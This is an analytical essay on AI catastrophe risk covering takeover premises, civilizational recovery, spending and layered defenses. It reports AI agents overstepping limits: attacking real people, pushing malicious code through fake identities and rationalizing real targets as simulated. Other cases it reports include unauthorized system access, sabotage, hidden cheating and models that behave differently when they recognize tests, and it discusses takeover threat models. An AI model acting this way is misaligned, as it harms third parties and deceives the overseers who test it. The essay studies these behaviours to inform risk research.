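One of the clearest examples of an early failure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Incident Report* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times in all, with seven models. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

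Agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in ten runs. These were nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. But AISI said that in several cases people had only narrowly stopped the agent, through their own vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

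AISI concluded that the agents acted this way to complete the task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible unless the agent went beyond its limits, but in others the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed for the intended solution.

A follow-up, AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), examined why Mythos 5 went ahead. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports the main results. AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Researchers repeatedly edited this summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When they asked the model whether attacking would be harmful, it answered yes, but still attacked.

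The model often justified this by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated. It never mistook simulated targets for real ones, which suggests that it reasoned toward whatever conclusion let it continue. AISI cautions that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish why it acted as it did, and that the tests covered only cybersecurity.

Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. But AISI found similar unauthorized attacks by other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a range of simulated scenarios.

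### Whether such incidents are smaller versions of a takeover

An event counts as a smaller version of a disaster only if it comes from the same mechanism. The attack on the software project shares part of the mechanism of a takeover, because the agent used deception to try to get around a maintainer who stood between it and its goal. That supports the second premise. But the goal was a task that people had set, and it would have ended once the agent found the protected data. A takeover requires a goal that makes lasting control useful, and there is no sign that the agent sought lasting control of anything.

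The incident also counts slightly against the third premise, since the agent didn't wait for a better moment and had little chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares expect clumsy failures from weak systems, so they could reply that they aren't worried about systems a human reviewer can stop. That reply is consistent with their argument, but it makes the premise hard to test, because no early failure can be evidence against the premise if every AI that fails early counts as too weak to be relevant.

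Other incidents have been of a similar size. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after a misconfigured test let them reach the internet. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

More ordinary failures are common. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that on very difficult tasks, AIs quite often cheat and don't make this clear in their results. This is misalignment, but it is closer to hiding shoddy work than to trying to seize power.

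We can't use these incidents to estimate how AI disasters vary in size, because fitting a power law requires events of different sizes and none of the 19 actions in AISI's exercise is known to have caused a death. Public databases of AI incidents include more serious harm, but they rely mostly on news reports and mix faked videos, biased software and self-driving car crashes. An exponent fitted to that mix would describe only those kinds of incidents, and extending it to an AI takeover would repeat the mistake of extending a curve for truck bombs to human extinction.

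### Tests that a model recognizes

Good behavior in tests is weak evidence if a model can tell it is being tested. In another set of tests, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations. AISI's October study of the software attack has a similar limitation, according to The Indian Express, since models might act differently if they know they are in a simulation or an alignment test.

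Opus 4.7 may be better behaved in general, or only when it recognizes a test. Suppose an aligned model passes 99 percent of tests, while an unaligned model that is waiting to act passes 99 percent of the tests it recognizes and half of the others. If the unaligned model recognizes one test in ten, a pass lowers the probability that a model is unaligned from 50 to 36 percent, but if it recognizes nine in ten, a pass lowers it only to 49 percent.

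A model that was biding its time would behave better in tests than elsewhere. Mythos 5 seems to have had the opposite problem, since it excused a real attack as only a simulation. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in its own earlier incidents. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use, and researchers can't correct the results without knowing which effect is stronger.

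An absence of incidents would not settle the matter either. The AIs could have harmless goals, they could be waiting to act on harmful ones, or a slightly more capable model could be the first to develop harmful goals. Examining a model's internals to identify its goals could in principle distinguish these cases, but MIRI argues that researchers are nowhere near being able to do this reliably.

### After a takeover

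Medieval Europe recovered from the Black Death after the epidemic ended, but an AI that had taken power would still be there, and its reasons for taking power would also be reasons to keep people from regaining it. The fourth premise therefore largely follows from the second, as long as the AI's rule lasts. It might not last, because the AI's machines could fail or rival AIs could destroy each other. A 0.1 percent chance of collapse each year would give its rule an even chance of ending within about 700 years. Whether people could then recover would depend on how many were left and whether the Earth could still feed them.

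The argument that humanity would be totally defeated is stronger than the argument that everyone would die. Muehlhauser expected a superintelligence to neutralize the people it recognized as threats, but a few million farmers without weapons or computers might not be a threat. If so, they would survive unless its factories, mines or power plants made the Earth uninhabitable. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research distinguishes deaths during a takeover from deaths caused by the AI's later expansion. An AI might win without much violence and then destroy the environment people need, or it might kill billions to win and then spare the rest.

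Carl Shulman, in a comment under Beckstead's post for GiveWell, thought an AI catastrophe would be substantially more likely to cause human extinction than to end technological civilization. He expected most of the long-run loss to come from an AI civilization that was much less valuable than the alternative, or that also failed to survive, rather than from human extinction itself.

A takeover can be all-or-nothing for control, however many people die, because when two sides want incompatible futures, usually only one can have the final say. But control can sometimes be divided. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible plans for the world and shared it for decades because neither could safely defeat the other. People and AIs might reach a similar standoff if neither side could win, which is another reason the first premise matters so much.

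### Losing control slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any AI attacking them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their leverage, and losing it in one area weakens their protections in others. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who are then less able to regulate those companies.

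Gradual loss of control has many intermediate stages. People might lose most of their influence over the economy while still controlling the police and the courts, and they could notice and object at each step. The outcome would be all-or-nothing only if, past some point, they could no longer reverse the process. Such a loss of control could end as badly as a sudden takeover, but the third premise would not apply, because no system would have to conceal anything.

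Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts a decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. How far the collapse spreads depends on how fragile society has become, much as the size of a forest fire depends on how much connected fuel has built up. Partial collapses are therefore possible, and this kind of AI catastrophe could well have many smaller versions.

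Neither account has much direct evidence yet. Both rely on long chains of social cause and effect that are at least as uncertain as the argument about takeover. But they show that a catastrophe caused by AI doesn't have to be all-or-nothing.

### Misuse

When people use AI to do harm, the size of the disaster depends on what they want and what they can do with the system. A fraudster wants money, a terrorist may want thousands of deaths, and a government at war may want to destroy an army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges of rapid AI progress, even if AI systems are aligned. Such weapons could kill any number of people. An autocracy might kill relatively few and still last forever, in which case people would lose control of their future to other people.

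Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe an intermediate disaster of this kind. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that decimates the population, and AI companies respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example to show how people could draw the wrong lesson from a warning, but the attack would also be a catastrophe from AI that killed a large share of humanity and left the rest alive.

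Misuse could also make a later takeover more likely. Beckstead wrote for GiveWell that the risk of a misaligned superintelligence would be significantly higher if an authoritarian regime in a violent world built the superintelligence than if capable scientists in open societies did. A war that killed hundreds of millions could therefore contribute to a total loss of control decades later, even if AI had no part in the war.

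### Which premises carry the claim

Nobody can estimate the probabilities with confidence, but made-up numbers can illustrate what each premise contributes. Suppose unaligned AI made 100 serious takeover attempts and 80 succeeded. Of those 80, 30 kill everyone, 30 kill at least a tenth of humanity but leave survivors, and 20 kill less than a tenth. The other 20 attempts fail, but 10 of those still kill at least a tenth of humanity.

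Seventy of the attempts kill at least a tenth of humanity, and 30 of those kill everyone, so the extinction ratio is 43 percent. The control ratio is the share of permanent takeovers among events that kill at least a tenth of humanity or end in a takeover. If every takeover is permanent, this is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. The other rows each change one assumption.

| Assumption | Extinction ratio | Ratio for loss of control |
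|---|---|---|
| As described | 43% | 89% |
| Half of all attempts fail instead of a fifth | 30% | 67% |
| Only 10 takeovers kill everyone and 50 leave survivors after killing at least a tenth | 14% | 89% |
| A quarter of takeovers do not last, all of them with survivors | 43% | 67% |
| As described, plus 50 misuse disasters that kill at least a tenth but not everyone, without a takeover | 25% | 57% |

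The last row gives the same extinction ratio as the tournament experts' medians. The experts could therefore have believed that an AI takeover is mostly all-or-nothing and still expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

The claim about control depends mainly on the first premise. If any AI that can kill a tenth of humanity can also defeat the rest, few attempts will kill that many people and fail. If many systems can kill that many but can't defeat the rest, the claim holds only if they recognize their limits and wait, so it depends more on the third premise. That premise is weaker than the first because it requires patience from systems that developers may soon replace, and Mythos 5 showed none. The fourth premise is fairly secure for a system that has defeated everyone, though nobody can show that its rule would be permanent.

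The claim about deaths needs more than the four premises. If they hold, an AI has a reason to take power away from people, but it would kill everyone only if it also used up what people need to live and did not care enough to spare them. Yudkowsky and Soares think both are likely. Someone who disagrees can still treat control as all-or-nothing, but should expect a much wider range of death tolls.

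## How much to spend on moderate and on extreme catastrophes

An AI takeover that killed everyone would cause twice as many deaths as one that killed half of humanity. If we also count the people who would have lived later, the loss could be far more than twice as large. How to divide a budget between moderate and extreme catastrophes therefore depends on whose lives we count. The simplest case is to count only people alive today.

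### Counting only people alive now

Suppose each death counts the same whether one person dies or a billion do. A risk then matters in proportion to its expected deaths, regardless of how those deaths are split between small and large disasters. The two invented risks below have the same expected deaths, but one produces disasters of many sizes and the other is all-or-nothing.

| Deaths in one event | Spread-out risk, chance per year | All-or-nothing risk, chance per year |
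|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | None |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | None |
| 8 billion | None | 1 in 200,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Both risks give each person a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying in any year. A program that cut either risk by a tenth would save 4,000 lives a year on average, so it would be worth the same amount of money whichever risk it cut.

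The two risks would not look the same to voters. Over a century, the spread-out risk has a 67 percent chance of causing at least one disaster, while the all-or-nothing risk has a 1 in 2,000 chance. A government could spend money on the all-or-nothing risk for centuries without any visible result. That makes the budget hard to defend in public, even though the lives at stake are worth just as much.

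Someone who gives no weight to future generations can still care a great deal about extinction. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* makes this point by counting the 7.6 billion people then alive, all of whom would die early. When catastrophe sizes follow a power law with α below 1, the largest events cause most of the expected deaths. Even a budget meant only to protect people alive today should then go mostly to extreme events, if spending is equally effective against catastrophes of every size.

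### Adding future generations

Extinction also prevents every later life, which a lesser catastrophe does only if the survivors never recover. Suppose that, in the example above, civilization fails to recover from 1 percent of the events that kill a billion people and always recovers from smaller ones. The all-or-nothing risk would then be 50 times as bad for the long-term future, although the two risks are equally bad for people alive now.

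In his GiveWell post, Beckstead calls an event that kills hundreds of millions of people "Level 1" and one that causes human extinction "Level 2." He grants that the very long-term future may matter more than anything else, and he guesses that, leaving AI aside, the two levels threaten that future to about the same extent. He thinks Level 1 events are much more likely for nearly every danger, and that there is some chance civilization would not fully recover from one. For AI, he thinks the two levels may be about equally likely. Many people who put the same weight on the long-term future conclude instead that only Level 2 events deserve much attention, because they think humanity would recover from anything less.

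The argument comes down to one inequality. Take all events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, a higher bar than Beckstead's. A share e of them, the extinction ratio, kills everyone. The remaining share, 1 − e, leaves survivors, and their civilization never recovers with probability r. If a permanent failure to recover costs the future as much as extinction, the lesser events matter at least as much when

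(1 − e) · r ≥ e, or r ≥ e / (1 − e)

| Extinction ratio e | r at which lesser catastrophes matter as much | Their share of the long-run loss if r = 1% | Their share if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 16% | 66% |
| 50% | 100% | 1% | 9% |

When e is 0.1 percent, Beckstead's conclusion holds if survivors fail to recover from just one in every thousand lesser catastrophes. When e is 50 percent, it holds only if they never recover, and above 50 percent it doesn't hold for any value of r.

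The superforecasters' medians imply extinction ratios of 0.2 percent for natural pandemics, 1.3 percent for engineered ones and 1.9 percent for nuclear war. For these three risks, the r needed is almost the same as the ratio. For AI, the superforecasters' ratio is 18 percent and the r needed is 22 percent, while the experts' ratio is 25 percent and the r needed is 33 percent. The ratio for AI is probably higher still if permanent loss of control counts as well as extinction. Beckstead's exception for AI therefore seems right, at least for takeovers by unaligned systems.

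The inequality uses a single value of r, but r must depend on how many people die. With α = 0.62 and a soft cap, about 74 percent of the lesser events kill between a tenth and half of humanity, 19 percent kill between half and nine tenths, and 7 percent kill more than nine tenths. Suppose r is 0.1 percent for the mildest group, 1 percent for the middle one and 10 percent for the worst. The average is then 0.9 percent, and the worst group accounts for about 70 percent of it. So even if lesser catastrophes matter as much as extinction, most of their importance may come from those that kill nearly everyone.

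### Whether civilization would recover

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez considers what would happen to the survivors in three cases. If half of humanity died but roads, power lines and the climate were unharmed, she thinks it exceedingly unlikely that the rest would die out within a generation. If a nuclear war killed 90 percent and caused a nuclear winter, she thinks extinction very unlikely. Even if 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people in a damaged world, she thinks it fairly unlikely. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

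Survivors would start with leftover food, fuel, tools and books, which would give many of them time to learn how to farm or fish. One to two billion people are already subsistence farmers. Rodriguez also considers a counterexample, the Franklin expedition. More than 100 of its members died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for millennia, because they didn't know how to hunt there. But future survivors could stay in more familiar places and use survival manuals.

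Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45 percent. The result depends heavily on independence. If there were also a 1 percent chance of something that killed every group at once, such as a disease that kept spreading, the risk with 800 groups would be about 30 times higher.

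People who survived a collapse could still die out before rebuilding. In an unfinished draft, Rodriguez estimates that survivors who had lost even farming would need between 100 and 33,000 years to regain today's technology. She bases a natural extinction rate of about once in 870,000 years on how long the genus *Homo* has existed. At that rate, if rebuilding took 30,000 years, the chance of dying out first would be about 3 percent. Her estimates give a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovery from a collapse that severe, so r would be between 0.01 and 3 percent.

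This calculation assumes that people would eventually industrialize again, but there is only one example of an industrial revolution. Farming arose independently in several places, which suggests that it would return. *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse* summarizes the philosopher Karim Jebari's argument that industry may have been a "lucky shot", since China and Bengal had most of the usual ingredients and did not industrialize. Rodriguez replies that the world was so connected by the eighteenth century that Britain's methods spread before anyone else could have developed their own. A single case is therefore weak evidence that industrialization is either rare or inevitable. Historians Beckstead asked also disagreed. David Christian thought that some form of industrialization was bound to happen eventually, while Joel Mokyr thought it had depended on an unusual scientific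 culture in Europe.

The estimate also includes only natural causes of extinction during the rebuilding. Beckstead worries about a stall in which science stops but dangerous weapons remain. If those weapons added a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, the risk over a stall of 1,000 years would be about 10 percent, compared with 0.1 percent from nature. The survivors might also end up under a permanent dictatorship, or use up the easily reached fossil fuels before finding a replacement. More than two years after her draft, Rodriguez wrote that she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

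Beckstead doubts some people's suggestion that a setback could help by giving societies more time to mature before the most dangerous technologies arrive. He thinks a catastrophe that slowed technology could equally well slow or reverse social progress.

### What the Black Death can tell us

Medieval Europe is the best-studied case of a society that lost a large share of its people. *Pandemics and Cities* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2022) finds that the Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europeans and that cities took up to two centuries, on average, to regain their earlier populations. Ports, river towns and cities in trade networks grew fastest. Wages and incomes rose because workers were scarcer, but *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that the gains lasted in only some parts of Europe. Serfdom disappeared in western Europe, and states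 grew stronger.

So a society that was advanced for its time lost two fifths of its people but kept its institutions. But the plague left buildings, tools and livestock intact, which a nuclear war would not. Beckstead adds that the plague struck before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it can't show that such progress would survive a similar shock. He compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows little about trees and couldn't be confident that it would still become a great redwood after losing 40 percent of its branches.

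Modern societies also depend on each other more. Davies (2024), in *From Regions to the World*, argues that earlier collapses were regional and left other civilizations unharmed. He thinks today's single global civilization is less likely to collapse but unlikely to recover if it does. Rodriguez's best counterargument is that the damage would be uneven. A nuclear winter, for example, would cool the Southern Hemisphere much less than the Northern. Davies's argument is stronger against a quick recovery than against any recovery at all, because New Zealand could keep farming and stay literate even if it couldn't make computer chips.

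How fast the population rebounds matters too. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) argues that in standard population models, other causes can compete with preventing extinction. Alexandrie and Eden explain in a summary that the long-run case for focusing on extinction assumes the population would at least partly recover from a lesser catastrophe. If a catastrophe instead killed half of humanity and the survivors had children at the same rate as before, every later generation would be half as large as it would have been, and the catastrophe would prevent half as many future lives as extinction. Since future losses would be proportional to present deaths, counting future generations wouldn't change the comparison.

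In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez estimates that a population cut by 90 percent could recover in 100 years at the growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at a rate she associates with farming societies. Even the slower recovery requires growth of 1 percent a year. Europe's cities grew by only about a quarter of a percent a year after the Black Death, partly because plague kept returning. At that rate, recovery would take about 900 years, which is still short compared with the hundreds of thousands of years that humanity might last.

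None of this gives a precise value for r. For natural pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the values at which lesser catastrophes matter as much as extinction fall within Rodriguez's range of 0.01 to 3 percent, so Beckstead could be right or wrong about any of the three. For AI, his argument would need a value far above that range. The range itself may be too high, because most events that kill a tenth of humanity would not send survivors back to hunting and gathering, or too low, because it leaves out dictatorship and leftover weapons.

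### The next dollar

Even if extinction and lesser catastrophes threaten the future equally, the next dollar may do more good against one of them. Shulman made this point in a comment on the GiveWell post. He agreed that the two threats are often similar in total, but argued that institutions mostly give extinction no extra priority for its long-run importance. For example, there was almost no scientific literature on nuclear winter or the most extreme climate change, so cheap opportunities might remain in those areas.

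Suppose each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same amount of risk. The value of an extra dollar is then proportional to the size of the problem divided by what people already spend on it. If extinction accounted for half as much long-run risk as lesser catastrophes but received a tenth as much money, an extra dollar would do five times as much good if spent on preventing extinction.

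Beckstead replied that lesser catastrophes are about as neglected as extinction. Few people worked on engineered pandemics of any size, and hardly anyone worked on misuse of advanced AI or on systems that escape control. Shulman accepted the individual points and agreed that neglect is only one of several factors. Their exchange dates from 2015, so it is a better guide to the reasoning than to where money is short now.

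### A case that rests on people alive today

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more even if future generations don't matter at all. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and apply the method American agencies use to judge safety rules:

1. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together they give a 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe, or 1.85 percent per decade.
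2. A package of measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade would lower that 1.85 percent by at least 0.1 percentage points.
3. Five billion deaths are at least 5/9 of humanity. If Americans face the same risk as everyone else, the package would save about 181,500 of their lives on average.
4. The lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion.
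5. If the whole benefit arrived after ten years and lost 7 percent of its value for each year of delay, it would be worth $646 billion today.

The benefits to the United States alone therefore justify the package's cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost. Under less cautious assumptions (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

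The second step is the weakest. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody can check this claim, though it sounds modest. To cover their cost, the measures have to reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or 3 percent of the assumed risk. If the true risk were a tenth as high, they would have to remove about a third of it, which is much harder to believe.

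The assumed risk may be too high. Ord's figure for AI covers every existential catastrophe, including a takeover that leaves most people alive, but the calculation assumes that each one kills at least 5 billion people. The superforecasters' medians for the same three dangers combine to about 0.9 percent per decade, half of Shulman and Thornley's figure, even though they include events that kill as little as a tenth of humanity.

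Part of the case doesn't depend on any such forecast. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of a pandemic like it by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed pandemic measures cost. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent one in five of them, which Shulman and Thornley think is easy. Because pandemics have smaller versions, people can justify this spending from experience, which nobody can do for AI takeover.

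In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a much larger figure for AI alone. If avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, and the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending was effective enough. In most of the cases Jones models, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or around $300 billion a year in the United States, even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $10 billion for AI over a decade. They estimated the cost of measures that had already been proposed, while Jones asked how much would be worth spending if more spending kept reducing the risk.

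On Ord's figures, only about one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would be an existential catastrophe, so a government that counts only people alive today would spend a larger share of its budget on preventing nuclear war than one that focuses on extinction for the sake of future generations. But Shulman and Thornley argue that the two governments would reduce total existential risk by similar amounts, because the most effective measures against AI and pandemics already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and later measures have less risk left to remove. For example, if one program halves the chance that an engineered disease starts to spread, a second program that halves the chance that a spreading disease becomes an existential catastrophe removes only half as much risk as it would have alone.

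The discount rate has a larger effect over long periods. At 7 percent a year, a life saved in a hundred years counts about 1/870 as much as a life saved now, so future generations barely affect the calculation. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a rate of zero for its main results, on the grounds that people's lives matter equally whenever they live.

### Grilo's argument for saving lives in normal times

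Grilo, whose estimates of extinction risk from war are among the lowest, argues that saving lives in ordinary years does more even for the long-term future. Let R be the population at the start of a period divided by the population at the end, so that R is 2 if half of humanity dies and 10 if nine tenths do. He makes three assumptions:

1. R follows a power law.
2. The value of saving a life is proportional to R, because each person matters more to the future when fewer are left.
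3. Saving a life costs the same at every R.

The probability density of R is proportional to R^(−α−1). Multiplying it by R, the value of a life, gives R^(−α), which falls as catastrophes get worse. Grilo derives an α of 0.153 from the superforecasters' medians, which makes saving lives worth about a third as much when R is a thousand times higher. His own lower estimate of extinction risk gives an α of 0.313, which reduces the value to about an eighth.

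Grilo's first assumption is nearly the same as a soft cap. Under Hanson's formula, an event with nominal toll S in a population T gives R = 1 + S/T, so a power law for S becomes one for R when R is large. The assumption favors Grilo's conclusion because the last survivors are extremely hard to kill under a soft cap. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that it makes extinction almost impossible from the outset, and that a new technology could cause a dragon king. Grilo answered that the tails for solar storms and war deaths fall faster than a power law. Cotton-Barratt replied that no data exist on catastrophes that kill most of humanity, so the shape of that part of the curve has to come from theory.

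A more serious problem is that Grilo compares densities, which describe slices of equal width, such as R from 10 to 11 and R from 10,000 to 10,001. Real programs protect against a range of catastrophes, and the ranges get wider as the catastrophes get larger. On the superforecasters' exponent, a catastrophe with R from 10,000 to 100,000 is about a third as likely as one with R from 10 to 100, but each life saved in it counts a thousand times as much. Saving lives in the larger catastrophe is then worth about 350 times as much, which reverses his conclusion.

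The commenter Stan made a similar objection to Grilo's example about war, and Grilo conceded that Stan might be right. The example also seems to use the wrong exponent. Grilo sets α to 1.6, based on published estimates of 1.35 to 1.74. Those look like density exponents, since the exceedance exponents for war are between 0.41 and 0.80. If so, the correct α is about 0.6.

| Expected deaths in wars 1,000 times as deadly, compared with the smaller wars | α = 1.6 | α = 0.6 |
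|---|---|---|
| Slices of equal width | 63,000 times fewer | 63 times fewer |
| Ranges covering one factor of ten | 63 times fewer | 16 times more |

Correcting both the comparison and the exponent makes the larger wars more important. Preventing small wars might still be the better use of money if it were much cheaper, but the distribution of war sizes gives no reason to expect that.

Grilo also has a broader doubt that doesn't depend on these calculations. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, he argues that the effects of nearly everything people do fade within decades. If so, preventing extinction this century would add much less to the distant future than the size of that future suggests. Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion from background risk. The objection does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's argument, because they count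 mostly people alive today.

### Probability, cost and small chances

How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely it is, whether the risk follows a power law or is all-or-nothing. If a physics accident that destroyed the Earth had a 1 in a billion chance of happening each year, it would cause only 8 expected deaths a year. At $7 million per life, eliminating that risk would be worth at most $56 million a year to people alive now. Counting future generations would raise that figure enormously, but it would also do so for every other extinction risk. An AI takeover that killed everyone and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year would still be a million times more urgent.

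The right budget also depends on how much spending would reduce the risk. No program could stop a nearby star from exploding. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about whether particular nuclear policies make war less likely, so spending more on a large, well-documented danger may still do little to reduce it. Extra money tends to do more against a risk that has been neglected. When they wrote, the world spent less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, while the United States alone had spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

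A harder disagreement is about very small probabilities. Suppose the future could hold 10 million billion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average, which by that measure is better than a hospital that is certain to save 1,000. Shulman and Thornley think no democracy could keep to a policy based on such calculations, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. A government could avoid this by ignoring every probability below some threshold, but the threshold would be arbitrary. It could also lead the government to ignore a substantial risk, since a thousand separate dangers that each have a 1 in a million chance of happening together create about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one will.

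Some small probabilities are well supported, such as that of a 10 km asteroid impact, but the probability of an AI catastrophe is disputed. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million should use an average of about 1 in 2,000, nearly all of which comes from the pessimistic estimate. Whether to spend the money then depends on whether the pessimistic estimate has a 50% chance of being right, a 1% chance, or none.

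Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $10 billion AI safety program would be worth its cost to Americans if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. That chance is small, but no record of past results could show whether a program achieves it, so a government would have to judge the argument for how the research would prevent an AI takeover.

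## Prevention, response and learning from smaller events

After a government decides how much to spend on a danger, it has to choose between preventing disasters, containing them once they start, and helping people survive them. All three can save lives in a pandemic. But if a disaster would kill everyone, trying to help people survive it is useless, and containing it may be impossible.

### Three layers of defense

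*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats these options as layers. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to happen, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. A danger has to get through every layer to kill everyone, so the chance of extinction over a given period is a product:

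p = c · g · e

Here c is the chance that a catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If "global" means that at least a tenth of humanity dies, e is the extinction ratio.

Suppose that for some danger c is 20 percent per century, g is 10 percent and e is 5 percent.

| Measure | Chance of any catastrophe | Chance of a global one | Chance of extinction |
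|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Prevention halves c | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Response halves g | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Resilience halves e | 20% | 2% | 0.05% |

Halving any of the three rates halves the chance of extinction. But prevention also halves the number of smaller catastrophes, which resilience of this kind leaves unchanged. A government that counts only people alive today should therefore prefer prevention if the measures cost the same.

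Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn against comparing changes in percentage points. Lowering c by two points, from 20 to 18 percent, cuts the chance of extinction by a tenth, while lowering e from 5 to 3 percent cuts it by 40 percent. They suggest asking how many times a given sum could halve each rate. A rate close to 100 percent is usually hard to halve. For example, nobody can do much between the impact of a large asteroid and its worldwide effects, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. If every layer has a decent chance of working, a large budget should cover all three, because the cheap measures in any one layer soon run out.

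Response works best against dangers that grow in many steps. If infections double every four days, acting 12 days earlier means dealing with an eighth as many.

### An adversary that defeats two layers together

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI that kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. They call this an "agency risk", because someone or something is deliberately trying to reach everyone and can anticipate the survivors' plans. Their calculation leaves out interactions between layers, but such an adversary may create a strong interaction.

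Suppose that 1 in 20 of the catastrophes in the example above comes from an adversary that always defeats both response and resilience. The others still face failure rates of 10 and 5 percent. The chance of extinction is then

20% × (5% × 100% + 95% × 10% × 5%) ≈ 1.1%

The chance of extinction is now 1.10 percent, 11 times higher than before, and the adversary accounts for nine tenths of it. Halving the failure rate of response to ordinary disasters now lowers that chance only to 1.05 percent.

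That failure would be easy to miss because the overall g would fall by a third, from 14.5 to 9.8 percent. But e would rise from 38 to 54 percent, because the better response mostly stops disasters that people would have survived anyway. Prevention still halves the total if it works equally well against the adversary. So the more a danger resembles an AI takeover that nobody can stop once it starts, the more of the budget should go to prevention.

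### What moderate disasters supply

When a danger produces disasters of many sizes, the smaller ones give people practice for the larger ones. Laboratories that test for influenza every winter can switch to testing for a new virus, and doctors who have worked through one epidemic know which supplies run out first. Each outbreak also adds data on how the disease spreads, and voters who have just lived through one may agree to pay for defenses.

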